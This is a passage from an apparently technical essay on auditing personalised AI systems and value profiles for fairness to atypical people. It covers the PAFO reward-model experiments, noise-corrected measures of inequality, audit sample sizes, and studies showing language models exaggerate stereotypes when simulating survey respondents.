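Philosophers call this "levelling down". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common in machine learning because researchers define fairness as a small gap between groups. A method can then count as fair by harming the better-served group, even if this helps nobody.

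Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a common method that sets a separate decision threshold for each demographic group to equalise their error rates. On data from a large American census survey, the method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in both the whole population and the worst-served group. On a measure that gives both possible outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively.

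The same thing can happen in deployed products. Meta changed how it delivers adverts to comply with a discrimination settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. An audit of value profiles could require, for instance, 70% accuracy in every stratum. If even an ideal predictor couldn't reach 70% for atypical people from the answers it was shown, the developer would have to ask those people more questions. If the audit instead required closing the accuracy gap between typical and atypical people, the developer could comply by predicting typical people less well.

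Accuracy levels also need a baseline, because a system can score well while knowing little about the person. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), models that predicted which of two chatbot answers a user would prefer were right 70–75% of the time with no information about the user. Many people like clear, well-organised answers, so models can often predict a preference from the general quality of the answers. With the user's actual criteria, accuracy rose to 98–99%. An auditor should therefore also run the system without showing it any of the person's answers, and report how much seeing those answers improves accuracy in each stratum.

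### The PAFO experiments

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) directly tests whether personalised systems serve people with rare preferences worse. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give answers people prefer. A personalised reward model also receives information about the user. In each test, the model had to pick which of two answers the user preferred, so random guessing would be right half the time.

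The researchers used two datasets, and the appendix makes clear that every user in both is simulated.

In Personal-LLM, each prompt has eight candidate answers, and ten existing reward models have scored each answer. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users by giving each a random set of weights over the ten models. A user's favourite answer is the one with the highest weighted score, and each pair contains the favourite and the lowest-scoring answer to the same prompt. Each user had 20 pairs for training and 20 for testing.

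On DSP, each prompt has five answers in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority is the users who prefer the other three styles (entertainment, literature and plain), at 5% each.

For Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users with the lowest support rate. This is the average share of other users who agree with a user's choices:

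$$\mathrm{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{N_u(|U|-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N_u} \sum_{v \neq u} \mathbf{1}[v \text{ agrees with } u \text{ on pair } i]$$

where $N_u$ is the number of pairs for user $u$ and $|U|$ is the number of users. On DSP the support rate is simply the share of users who prefer the same style.

The comparison included a standard reward model, which ignores who the user is, and three existing personalised methods. VPL infers a hidden description of each user from their choices, GPO trains an extra network to predict preferences from a few examples, and P-RLHF learns a set of numbers for each user. Two simple fairness methods build on P-RLHF. Reweighting gives minority examples a weight of 1.1 to 1.3 during training, and regularisation adds a penalty for differences between users.

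PAFO, the researchers' own method, also starts from P-RLHF and works in three steps:

1. Train one model on all users. This model mostly learns the majority's preferences.
2. Train a copy further on each minority group, to get a specialist for that group.
3. Train a single model to reproduce, for each pair, the preference of the specialist for that user's group, while still learning from the users' real choices.

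The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Regularisation | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
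| Reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

The standard model was 31 points less accurate for the minority on Personal-LLM and 47 points less accurate on DSP. Personalisation didn't reliably help. On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO were both worse for the minority than the model that ignored the user.

VPL's results also show why one summary measure isn't enough. Its slope of accuracy on support rate was 0.74, compared with 0.77 for the standard model, so it was slightly fairer by that measure. But it was 6 points less accurate than the standard model for the minority, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was 36 points instead of 31.

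PAFO had the best minority accuracy on both datasets, with little or no loss for the majority. But most of the improvement over the standard model came from P-RLHF, which accounts for 38 of the 43 points on DSP. On Personal-LLM, the minority's results come from 15 users with 20 test pairs each, and PAFO got 225 of those 300 pairs right, compared with 220 for reweighting. The results table has no margins of error, and a lead of five pairs could easily be chance, though the gaps of 31 and 47 points are far too large for that.

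### What accuracy below chance implies

Random guessing on a two-way choice would be right about half the time. The standard model was right only 31.47% of the time for the DSP minority, so its predictions were based on wrong information about these users, not just a lack of information. Reversing every prediction for them would have been right 68.53% of the time.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a standard reward model, trained on everyone's choices together, is equivalent to a majority vote. On DSP, such a vote would rank academic answers first and business answers second.

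Now take a user who likes literary answers. Each test pairs a literary answer with one of the other four styles, picked at random. In half of the pairs, the other answer is academic or business, and the majority vote is always wrong. In the other half, it is another minority style. The vote is then right half the time on average over the three minority groups, because whichever style it ranks higher, one group gains and another loses. The expected accuracy is

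$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 25\%$$

which isn't far from what Zhao and colleagues observed.

If an audit of value profiles finds accuracy below chance in some stratum, people there would be better off if the system guessed their answers by coin flip. A developer can't fix this by reversing the predictions for that stratum, because the system can't tell who belongs to it. Until it can, not inferring those answers at all would be safer.

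### The specialist that helped one group and hurt the other

Zhao and colleagues also tested a model specialized for the minority on both minority and majority users. On Personal-LLM, it raised minority accuracy by 16 points, from 70.33% to 86.67%, but lowered majority accuracy by 15 points, from 89.29% to 74.47%. On DSP, minority accuracy rose by 13 points, while majority accuracy fell by 29.

On Personal-LLM, the gap shrank from 19 points to 12 and now favours the minority. Mean accuracy over all users also fell, from 86% to 76%, which an auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would miss and so call the change progress.

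The specialist predicted minority users' choices much better than the shared model did, with no more data about each user, so the shared model's lower accuracy was avoidable. However, some of the gain comes from the specialist being able to assume that every user is in the minority, while a shared model has to infer which users are.

### How far the PAFO result carries over

The appendix defines a user's support rate over that user's "preference dataset" and doesn't specify whether this includes the 20 test pairs. If it does, the sorting in the Personal-LLM results is partly circular, which would exaggerate the gap. The effect is probably small, because the simulated users never make slips. The DSP results don't have this problem, since a style's share of users doesn't depend on any scored pair.

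A bigger limitation is that the simulated users vary so little. Zhao and colleagues drew the weights on Personal-LLM from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.001, which puts nearly all of a user's weight on one of the ten reward models. (The expected sum of the squared weights is 0.991, where 1 would mean all the weight is on a single model.) The 100 users therefore have only about ten distinct tastes, and the 15 minority users probably share two or three. The users on DSP have exactly five tastes.

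Neither dataset includes anyone with a cross-cutting combination of values, such as a churchgoer who supports stricter gun laws. The minority users differ from the majority only in the kind of answer they like. The experiments are strong evidence that training on pooled data can favor the majority at the expense of people with rare preferences, but they don't test rare combinations of common preferences. They also test only users the model has trained on, not new people who have just answered ten questions.

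*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the Personal-LLM test with only eight simulated users. One user agreed with the majority vote on just 33% of pairs. A standard reward model failed to capture that user's preferences, a personalised model shared by all users captured them only partly, and a separate model for each user succeeded.

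Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if the majority vote matches fewer than half of that person's choices. This cut-off can miss disagreement. In another of their datasets, the six users never all agreed on a pair, but the majority vote matched each user's choices 51–59% of the time, so none of them counted as a minority user.

### Equal accuracy over clusters

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its reward model first describes what the user seems to want and writes a scoring guide, then uses both to score the answers. The paper tests the model on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, many about values and controversial topics.

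Zhang and colleagues grouped the data into 50 clusters of similar preferences. The smallest had 18 test samples and the largest had 930. Average accuracy was 0.6532 over all samples and 0.6521 when every cluster counted equally. They conclude that the model doesn't favour majority groups.

The comparison between those two averages is narrower than it looks. If cluster $c$ has $n_c$ samples and accuracy $A_c$, then

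$$A_{\text{all samples}} - A_{\text{equal clusters}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_c, A_c)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average cluster size. A difference near zero means only that larger clusters don't get higher accuracy. Accuracy could still vary a lot between clusters of the same size, and it ranged from 58% to 75%.

That range is probably due to chance, which is evidence in the model's favour. Clusters averaged 155 samples, so even if every cluster had the same true accuracy, their measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of at least 3.8 points, and the observed standard deviation was 4.0. The check can also detect a problem. A standard reward model was 63.44% accurate over all samples but 60.64% accurate when clusters counted equally, so it apparently did worse on the small clusters.

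Clusters can still hide atypical individuals, just as demographic groups can. If a tenth of the samples in every cluster came from people with unusual values, and the model was 45% accurate for them and 67.4% accurate for everyone else, the two averages would be equal despite the 22-point gap in accuracy.

The way Zhang and colleagues formed the clusters makes this more likely. They grouped the model's descriptions of what users want, so if the model describes an unusual person as typical, that person's data goes into the typical cluster. Because the model writes a new description for each request, one person's data can also be split between several clusters.

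The two studies are therefore compatible. *PAFO* found large gaps between simulated users with known rare tastes, while *P-GenRM* found no gap between large and small groups of real data. To test whether *P-GenRM* fails unusual people, an auditor could use PRISM participants' survey answers to score how typical each person is, then compare accuracy across levels of typicality. The test set has about 11 samples per participant, which is too few to measure accuracy for one person but enough to compare groups.

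### How much inequality chance produces

Suppose a system is perfectly fair, with a true accuracy of 75% for everyone, and the auditor scores 20 answers per person. If errors on different answers are independent, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20}} = 0.097$$

and the CV is 0.097/0.75 = 0.13. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.07. On DSP, PAFO had a CV of 0.131 and a Gini coefficient of 0.073, close to what this fair system would get.

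This problem most affects the measured accuracy of the worst-served tenth. For the same fair system, the tenth of people with the lowest measured accuracy would average about 57%, an 18-point shortfall due entirely to chance. The auditor can avoid this by using half of each person's scored answers to pick the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure its accuracy. For the fair system, accuracy on that other half would average 75%.

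The worst-served group can also change from one training run to the next. When Tomar retrained the same model, changing only the random seed and therefore the sampled data, a different demographic group came last in 58% of the comparisons. He recommends publishing every audit figure alongside the value such a rerun would give. A simple equivalent for value profiles is to simulate people whose profiles are all equally accurate, give them as many scored answers as the real people, and calculate every summary for them too.

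Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common measures of disparity between groups, including the range, the variance and a measure related to the Gini coefficient. All six overstated the true differences, especially when groups were small. An audit of individuals is an extreme case, since each person is a group with only a few answers.

### How many people the audit needs

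Averaging over a stratum removes much of the noise, but atypical people are few. Suppose an audit has 1,000 people, 50 of them atypical, and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$0.15\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{950}} = 0.022$$

For the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6 points. If the auditor observes a gap of 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6. Reporting this as "no gap" would be wrong, because a gap of 5 points is still quite possible.

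Here is how the smallest reliably detectable gap changes with the design, if each person originally has 20 scored answers and average accuracy is 75%:

| Design | Detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 50 atypical people and 950 typical | 6.1 points |
| The same people, with 40 scored answers each | 5.5 points |
| The same people, with unlimited scored answers | 4.8 points |
| 100 atypical people and 1,900 typical | 4.3 points |
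| 500 atypical people and 500 typical | 2.7 points |

Doubling the number of people improves this comparison more than adding any number of questions. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) likewise argues that collecting many measurements from each participant can't replace independent participants if the aim is to learn about a population.

The last design in the table makes the most efficient use of money spent on full interviews. The auditor gives many people a short questionnaire of the sorting questions, then invites everyone who turns out to be atypical and only some of the others. If atypical people are 5% of the population, the auditor would have to screen 10,000 people to find 500. The auditor could also recruit in waves until the interval around the gap is narrow enough, much as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes for tests of language models.

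Comparing two systems takes fewer people if both are tested on the same people and questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because much of the noise cancels out. If people's accuracies under the two systems correlate at 0.8, an audit with 50 atypical people can detect a change in their accuracy of about 4 points, compared with about 8 points if each system is tested on different people.

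The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap matters. With a big enough sample, a difference of half a percentage point will be statistically significant, but it means one more wrong answer in every 200 the system fills in.

### Separating real differences from noise

The simplest correction, which Lum and colleagues recommend, is to subtract the variance that noise would produce from the variance observed. If everyone has $n$ scored answers, each right or wrong, mean accuracy is $\mu$ and the observed variance of people's accuracies is $V$, then the estimated variance of their true accuracies is

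$$\hat\tau^2 = V - \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - V}{n-1}$$

This formula needs only a mean and a CV, so it can be applied to published results. Assuming 20 test pairs per user, the figures for DSP are as follows:

| Method | Reported CV | CV if all users had equal accuracy | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.274 | 0.141 | 17.3 points |
| P-RLHF | 0.151 | 0.122 | 7.0 points |
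| Reweighting | 0.137 | 0.126 | 4.2 points |
| PAFO | 0.131 | 0.118 | 4.5 points |

The standard model's accuracy varied widely between users, even after removing noise. PAFO has the lowest reported CV, but once noise is removed, its accuracy varies between users about as much as it does under reweighting. PAFO's CV is lower because its mean accuracy is higher, which leaves less room for random variation.

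Resampling can give misleading margins of error for this estimate. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero, and calculated 95% intervals by resampling people within each group. Without correction, the intervals never included zero. Subtracting the noise once didn't help, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. When they subtracted both layers, the intervals included zero in 99.7% of simulations. In an audit of individuals, the second layer arises only if the auditor resamples each person's answers, so resampling whole people avoids it.

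A multilevel model does the same job and can also account for typicality and for hard questions. It gives the probability that the system correctly predicts person $i$'s answer to question $j$ as

$$P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta t_i + u_i + v_j)$$

where $\Lambda$ again turns any number into a probability. The term $\beta t_i$ is the effect of typicality. The term $u_i$ is how much easier or harder person $i$ is to predict than others with the same typicality, and $v_j$ is how easy question $j$ is. The model assumes that the $u_i$ follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. If the differences between people are no larger than chance would produce, the estimated spread will be close to zero.

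$\beta$ then measures the gap in error between typical and atypical people, and the spread of $u_i$ measures the unevenness that remains. If $\beta$ is large and the spread is small, typicality explains most of who gets a bad profile. But a system with $\beta$ near zero and a large spread gives some people bad profiles for reasons unrelated to how unusual they are.

The model also improves the estimates for individuals by pulling each one toward the average, an effect called partial pooling. In a simplified form, the estimate for person $i$ is

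$$\tilde a_i = w\,a_i + (1-w)\,\bar a, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is average accuracy, $\tau^2$ is the real variance between people and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from noise. With 20 scored answers, average accuracy of 75% and an observed standard deviation of 0.15, the weight $w$ is 0.61. Someone whose measured accuracy is 50% then gets an estimate of 60%. If the real variance were zero, the estimate would be 75%, since the low score would be pure bad luck.

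Partial pooling can hide the gap an audit is meant to detect if the model leaves out typicality, because it pulls atypical people's estimates toward an average that mostly reflects typical people. When the model includes typicality, their estimates move toward the average for people who are about equally unusual.

Assuming a normal distribution can also cause problems, because a system may serve most people about equally well and fail a small group completely. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes an alternative in which true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions to separate real differences between test items from randomness in a system's responses. If the auditor treats people as the items, one part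 of the mixture can describe the small group that the system fails.

An auditor can check whether such a group exists by counting the people whose values are predicted poorly. If everyone's true accuracy were 75%, only about one person in 1,000 would have 8 or fewer correct predictions out of 20. If 20 in every 1,000 do, the auditor should look at what those people value.

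## Measuring whether errors push people toward the stereotype

Suppose two systems each get half of the churchgoer's ten scored answers wrong. The first makes him too liberal on some questions and too conservative on others, while the second makes him too conservative every time. His error is 0.5 under both systems, but the one-sided profile is likely to do more harm. An assistant that relies on it will misread him in the same way in every conversation about politics, and the profile looks so coherent that nobody has a reason to check it. When the assistant draws on several answers at once, errors in one direction add up, whereas scattered errors can partly cancel out. One-sided errors can also make a system do worse than a coin flip for a minority, as happened in *PAFO*.

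To measure the direction of errors, an auditor first has to define the stereotype. A workable definition is the usual answer among people in the reference population who share one prominent trait with the person, such as weekly church attendance. The auditor should choose the trait before looking at any errors and calculate the usual answers from people outside the test. Because a system may have learned a pattern that real people don't show, it also helps to run the system with that trait as its only input and record its predictions.

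### Errors with and against the pattern

For yes/no questions, the auditor can split the scored answers into those that follow the usual pattern and those that depart from it, then report accuracy for each. Here are two imaginary systems tested on 1,000 answers, of which 700 follow the pattern:

| | System that leans on the pattern | System that leans on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 700 answers that follow the pattern | 90% | 75% |
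| Accuracy on the 300 answers that depart from it | 30% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Share of errors that lean toward the stereotype | 75% | 37.5% |

The last row can be derived from the first two, because errors on answers that depart from the stereotype are always toward it, and errors on answers that follow the stereotype are always away from it.

Even an ideal predictor would usually show a gap between the first two rows, because the scored answers themselves determine which row they count in. A gap alone therefore doesn't prove that a system is at fault. For example, an ideal predictor that receives the same shown answers might be 85% accurate on following answers and 45% on departing ones. In that case, a system with 90% and 30% relies on the pattern more than the evidence justifies.

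### How far a graded answer is pulled

On a graded scale, the auditor can measure how much of the distance from the true answer to the stereotypical one the prediction covers:

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\hat{y}_{ij} - y_{ij}}{s_{ij} - y_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the person's answer, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the prediction and $s_{ij}$ is the stereotypical answer, which for graded questions is best set to the average among people who share the trait. Suppose a woman rates tradition 5 out of 6, while people who share the trait average 2. A prediction of 5 gives 0, a prediction of 3 gives 2/3, and a prediction of 2 gives 1. A prediction of 1 gives 4/3, which means the system has made her more extreme than the stereotype. A negative result means the error points away from the stereotype.

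The ratio has no value when the person's answer equals the stereotype, and it jumps around when the two are close. For a group of people, it is better to combine the answers before dividing:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{y}_{ij} - y_{ij})(s_{ij} - y_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} (s_{ij} - y_{ij})^2}$$

Even the best possible prediction will usually fall part of the way from a person's actual answers to the stereotype, because with limited information the most accurate guess is close to the average for similar people. If the shown answers can explain 40% of the variance in how people depart from the stereotype, the predictions with the smallest squared error will fall 60% of the way to it on average. A system whose predictions fall 80% of the way is moving people closer to the stereotype than accuracy requires.

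### Over-determination

A model can exaggerate a pattern and still make the same guesses as one that doesn't. Suppose 70% of people with view A also hold view B. One model gives B a probability of 70% for these people, and another gives it 95%. Both will guess that everyone with view A holds view B, so both are right 70% of the time.

| | Model that gives B 70% | Model that gives B 95% |
|---|---|---|
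| Accuracy of the best guess | 70% | 70% |
| Surprisal for a person who holds B | 0.51 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Surprisal for a person who departs from the pattern | 1.74 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Average surprisal | 0.88 bits | 1.35 bits |

The overconfident model gives a probability of 5% to the real answer of someone who departs from the pattern, a sixth of what it should be. Its average surprisal is also worse, because surprisal falls much less for people who follow the pattern than it rises for people who depart from it. Accuracy can still favor the overconfident model. If each model fills in the profile by drawing an answer at random from its probabilities, the overconfident model is right 68% of the time and the well-judged model 58%. For people who depart from the pattern, the overconfident model is right 5% of the time and the well-judged model 30%.

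Over-determination means treating one known fact about a person as more decisive for their other views than it is among real people. The usual way to measure it is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

To continue the example, suppose half the population holds view A, and 30% of the other half hold view B. View A then explains 16% of the variation in view B. In a model that gives people with view A a 95% probability of holding view B and everyone else a 5% probability, view A explains 81%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the difference between the model's figure and the human one the stereotyping index, which is 0.65 here. The model would still correctly predict that half the population holds view B, so comparing that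 prediction with poll results would not reveal the error.

Where possible, an auditor should use the system's probabilities to calculate how much of the variation in inferred view B is explained by view A. If a profile stores only the best guesses, everyone with view A is assigned view B and nobody else is, so view A explains 100% of the variation even when the underlying probabilities are perfect. People whose views depart from the usual pattern are still misread, but the remedy would be to store the uncertainty, because the model has learned the pattern correctly.

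### When the stereotype overrides a stated opinion

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) was an early test of this pull, using text that models generated rather than values they inferred. Liu and colleagues gave language models a persona that combined a demographic label with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending, and asked them to write statements that this person would agree with. They called a persona incongruous if survey respondents with that label were less likely than others to hold the opinion. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one, and it agreed closely with human judges.

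These are the average shares of statements that supported the right opinion, across seven models:

| Topic | Opinion alone | Label that fits the opinion | Label that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas. Compared with the column without a label, adding a label that fits the opinion barely changed steerability, while adding one that conflicts with it lowered steerability by 16 points on politics. Since the judge had only two opinions to choose from, every failure on an incongruous persona counted as support for the stance more typical of the label.

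Such people are common. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

All seven models are now obsolete. The strongest, GPT-3.5, already showed no such gap on gender, but on politics it still fell from 100% to 83.5%. The test is also easier than completing a profile, because the prompt states the unusual opinion outright. If a label can override an opinion stated in the same sentence, it could plausibly have more influence over one the model has to guess, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

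### Models that receive demographics or party

More recent studies give a model someone's demographic details, often with party or ideology, and compare its answers with those of real people. Chen and colleagues tested two Claude and two Llama models on American attitudes from the General Social Survey and on values from 63 countries in the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% of the variation among people and up to about 67% in a model's answers. Because political views barely predict people's confidence in banks, an audit that took its stereotypes only from survey data could miss this error.

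These two questions are extreme cases. The median stereotyping index on the American survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Some of that may come from sample size, because the researchers calculated the models' figures from about 100 people per question and the human figures from the full survey. In a sample of 100, a trait with five categories explains about 4% of the variation by chance. But sample size can't account for a jump from 10% to 60%, and the index was also above zero when models gave a probability for each option instead of a single answer. An auditor can avoid the sample size problem by calculating both figures on the same people.

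The exaggeration didn't make the models accurate. On the American questions, none of them beat a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models were right 17–28% of the time.

Models also exaggerate how strongly views on unrelated topics correlate. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then measured the correlations between answers on topics such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Across three American surveys and three model families, these correlations were 1.58 to 4.65 times as strong as among the real respondents. Two random halves of the human sample differed by less than 10% on this measure,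 so sampling noise doesn't explain the excess.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model in the study, had the highest figure. It answered all of a persona's questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other, and the researchers tested it on only one survey. The comparison therefore can't show that stronger models exaggerate more, but it gives reason to doubt that greater capability solves the problem.

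The important question for someone with a cross-cutting combination is whether a model uses both of the facts that make the person unusual. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested this in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, using 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey and groups such as Black Republicans. They asked eight models how 1,000 members of each group would answer, then compared the models' answers with the real group's.

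Their test compares a model's errors for people described by two facts with its errors for each fact separately. For example, a model might overstate one answer whenever a prompt mentions Republicans and another whenever it mentions Black Americans. If it uses both facts about Black Republicans, its errors for them should resemble the sum of the two sets of errors. If it uses only one fact, its errors should resemble those for that fact alone.

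The errors for a single fact matched better in 75–81% of comparisons, including 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. These percentages need a baseline because random variation sometimes makes the wrong explanation fit better. Using simulated errors based on GPT-4o-mini, Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated that a model would score 40% if it used both facts fully and 84% if it used only one. GPT-4o-mini scored 78%, which is 87% of the way from using both facts fully to using only one. Explicitly telling models to combine both identities did not improve the results.

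In real groups, by contrast, the opinions of people with two traits were close to what one would get by adding up how far each trait shifts opinion. The trait the models kept matched the one that mattered more to real people in 53–58% of cases, only slightly above the 50–52% expected by chance. The models dropped race and religion too often and kept gender too often.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) found that models relied on one fact in a similar way, the person's country, across 30 European countries. When one small model was given only gender, age and birth year, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, and adding more personal details didn't consistently improve it. The models barely distinguished between individuals within a country.

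Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, were no harder for models to simulate than common ones once they corrected for noise in the survey answers. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In the raw data, the models' errors were largest for rare combinations, but rare groups have few survey respondents, so the real answers are noisy as well.

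The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can estimate the average opinion of Republican atheists about as well as that of Republican Protestants and still replace an individual's unusual opinion with a typical one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured rarity by group membership, so their result doesn't show that people with rare combinations of values get equally good profiles. Their correction is still important for audits, because noise in a small group can easily look like a system failure.

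### How models can flatten groups and exaggerate them

Researchers have criticised language models both for making members of a group sound alike and for exaggerating groups into caricatures. A model can make both errors at once, understating differences within groups and overstating differences between them. Each error raises the share of variation that group membership explains.

Bang and colleagues found both errors in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.23 times the human gap, while the spread within each party was 0.41 times the human spread. To see how the errors combine, suppose party explains 10% of the variance among people, so one unit in ten lies between parties and nine lie within them. Variance scales with the square of these ratios, so the one unit between parties grows to about 5.0 and the nine within them shrink to about 1.5. Party now explains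 77% of the variance, a 7.7-fold increase, which is close to the 7.6-fold increase they report. Either error alone would have raised it to only 36–40%. Total variance has also fallen from 10 units to 6.5, so the simulated public is less varied overall even though its parties are further apart.

Both errors reduce accuracy for people who differ from their group. When the gap between groups is too wide, the expected answer for a Democrat moves further from the answer of a Democrat who holds a conservative view on that question. When the spread within a group is too narrow, any answer that differs from the expected one is treated as less likely than it is.

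A model can also exaggerate how much one group differs from the general population and miss how much another does. In the Pew data, about 22% of high earners would have to change their answers to a question about paying bills to match the general population, but GPT-4o-mini predicted 55%. On a question about job worries, 23% of Hispanic respondents would have to change theirs, but the model predicted exactly the same answers for Hispanic people as for everyone else. Across all topics, it exaggerated how far party and gender shift opinion. It got the effect of race about right on average, but tended to ignore race when the prompt also mentioned another trait.

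The evidence on spread within groups is mixed. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found slightly too much spread, in contrast to Bang and colleagues. The results probably differ partly because the studies questioned the models differently. A model that has to divide 1,000 imaginary people between the options can put some in each, while a model that plays one person has to pick a single option. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models came much closer to the real spread of answers when they gave probabilities than when they picked one option. An auditor should therefore measure spread in the same form that the system uses to store a profile.

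### Models that receive a person's own answers

None of the studies above directly tests profile completion, because a value profile is inferred from the person's own answers to other questions. A system that exaggerates how much a person's party predicts about them might draw more careful inferences from their answers, or it might exaggerate those too.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Suchecki and Florès gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, a set of 31 facts about each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents (500 from each of 28 countries). The facts were the person's country, nine personal circumstances such as age and income, and the person's answers to 21 questions about values. The models then had to answer, as that person, 15 questions about attitudes on topics such as trust, immigration and climate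 change.

The researchers used the same kind of regression to predict the real answers and the models' answers from the 31 facts. To make the results comparable, they expressed the explained variation as a share of the variation in people's answers:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the 31 facts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
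| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The 31 facts produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Some of this excess may arise because the models had to pick one option, which makes answers look too strongly tied to the facts even when the underlying probabilities are well judged. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models' conclusions were less accurate than the regression's as well as stronger. The regression's predictions would correlate with people's real answers at about 0.44, while the models' answers correlated with them at 0.28 and 0.26.

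The excess was largest for answers about values, which matter most here. These answers account for about a third of the explained variation among people, more than half for Gemini and about 70% for GPT-5-mini. In the table's units, that is roughly 0.06 for people and 0.31–0.33 for the models, so the models overstated the influence of a person's stated values about fivefold. For GPT-5-mini, nearly all of the excess came from values and very little from country or personal circumstances.

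The models also tended to rely on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. This could easily mislead a system that has to predict the churchgoer's view on immigration from his church attendance and his support for lower taxes. It may pick whichever fact seems more relevant and infer far too much from it.

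The study has limits as a test of profile completion. The models received the value answers along with demographics, so the study doesn't show what they would do with the answers alone. The prompt also replaced the survey's descriptions of each value with short labels, and asked the model to play "a consumer", although the questions were about politics and society. This much over-determination should hurt predictions most for people who depart from the usual pattern, but Suchecki and Florès report results for all respondents together rather than by how unusual their values are.

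### Attempts to reduce the pull

The easiest way to weaken exaggerated patterns is to make a model's answers more random. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), adding life stories to the prompt, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. With the model Qwen, these changes lowered the correlations between topics but also made the simulated people inconsistent. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart moved to the other side of the scale 8% of the time, compared with 15–18% for the simulated people.

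The researchers' own method randomly assigns each simulated person a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some departures from the party line, then keeps them fixed so that the person differs from their party in lasting ways. When the simulated people were about as consistent as real people, the method reproduced the correlations between topics better than all the alternatives, on three surveys and with two models.

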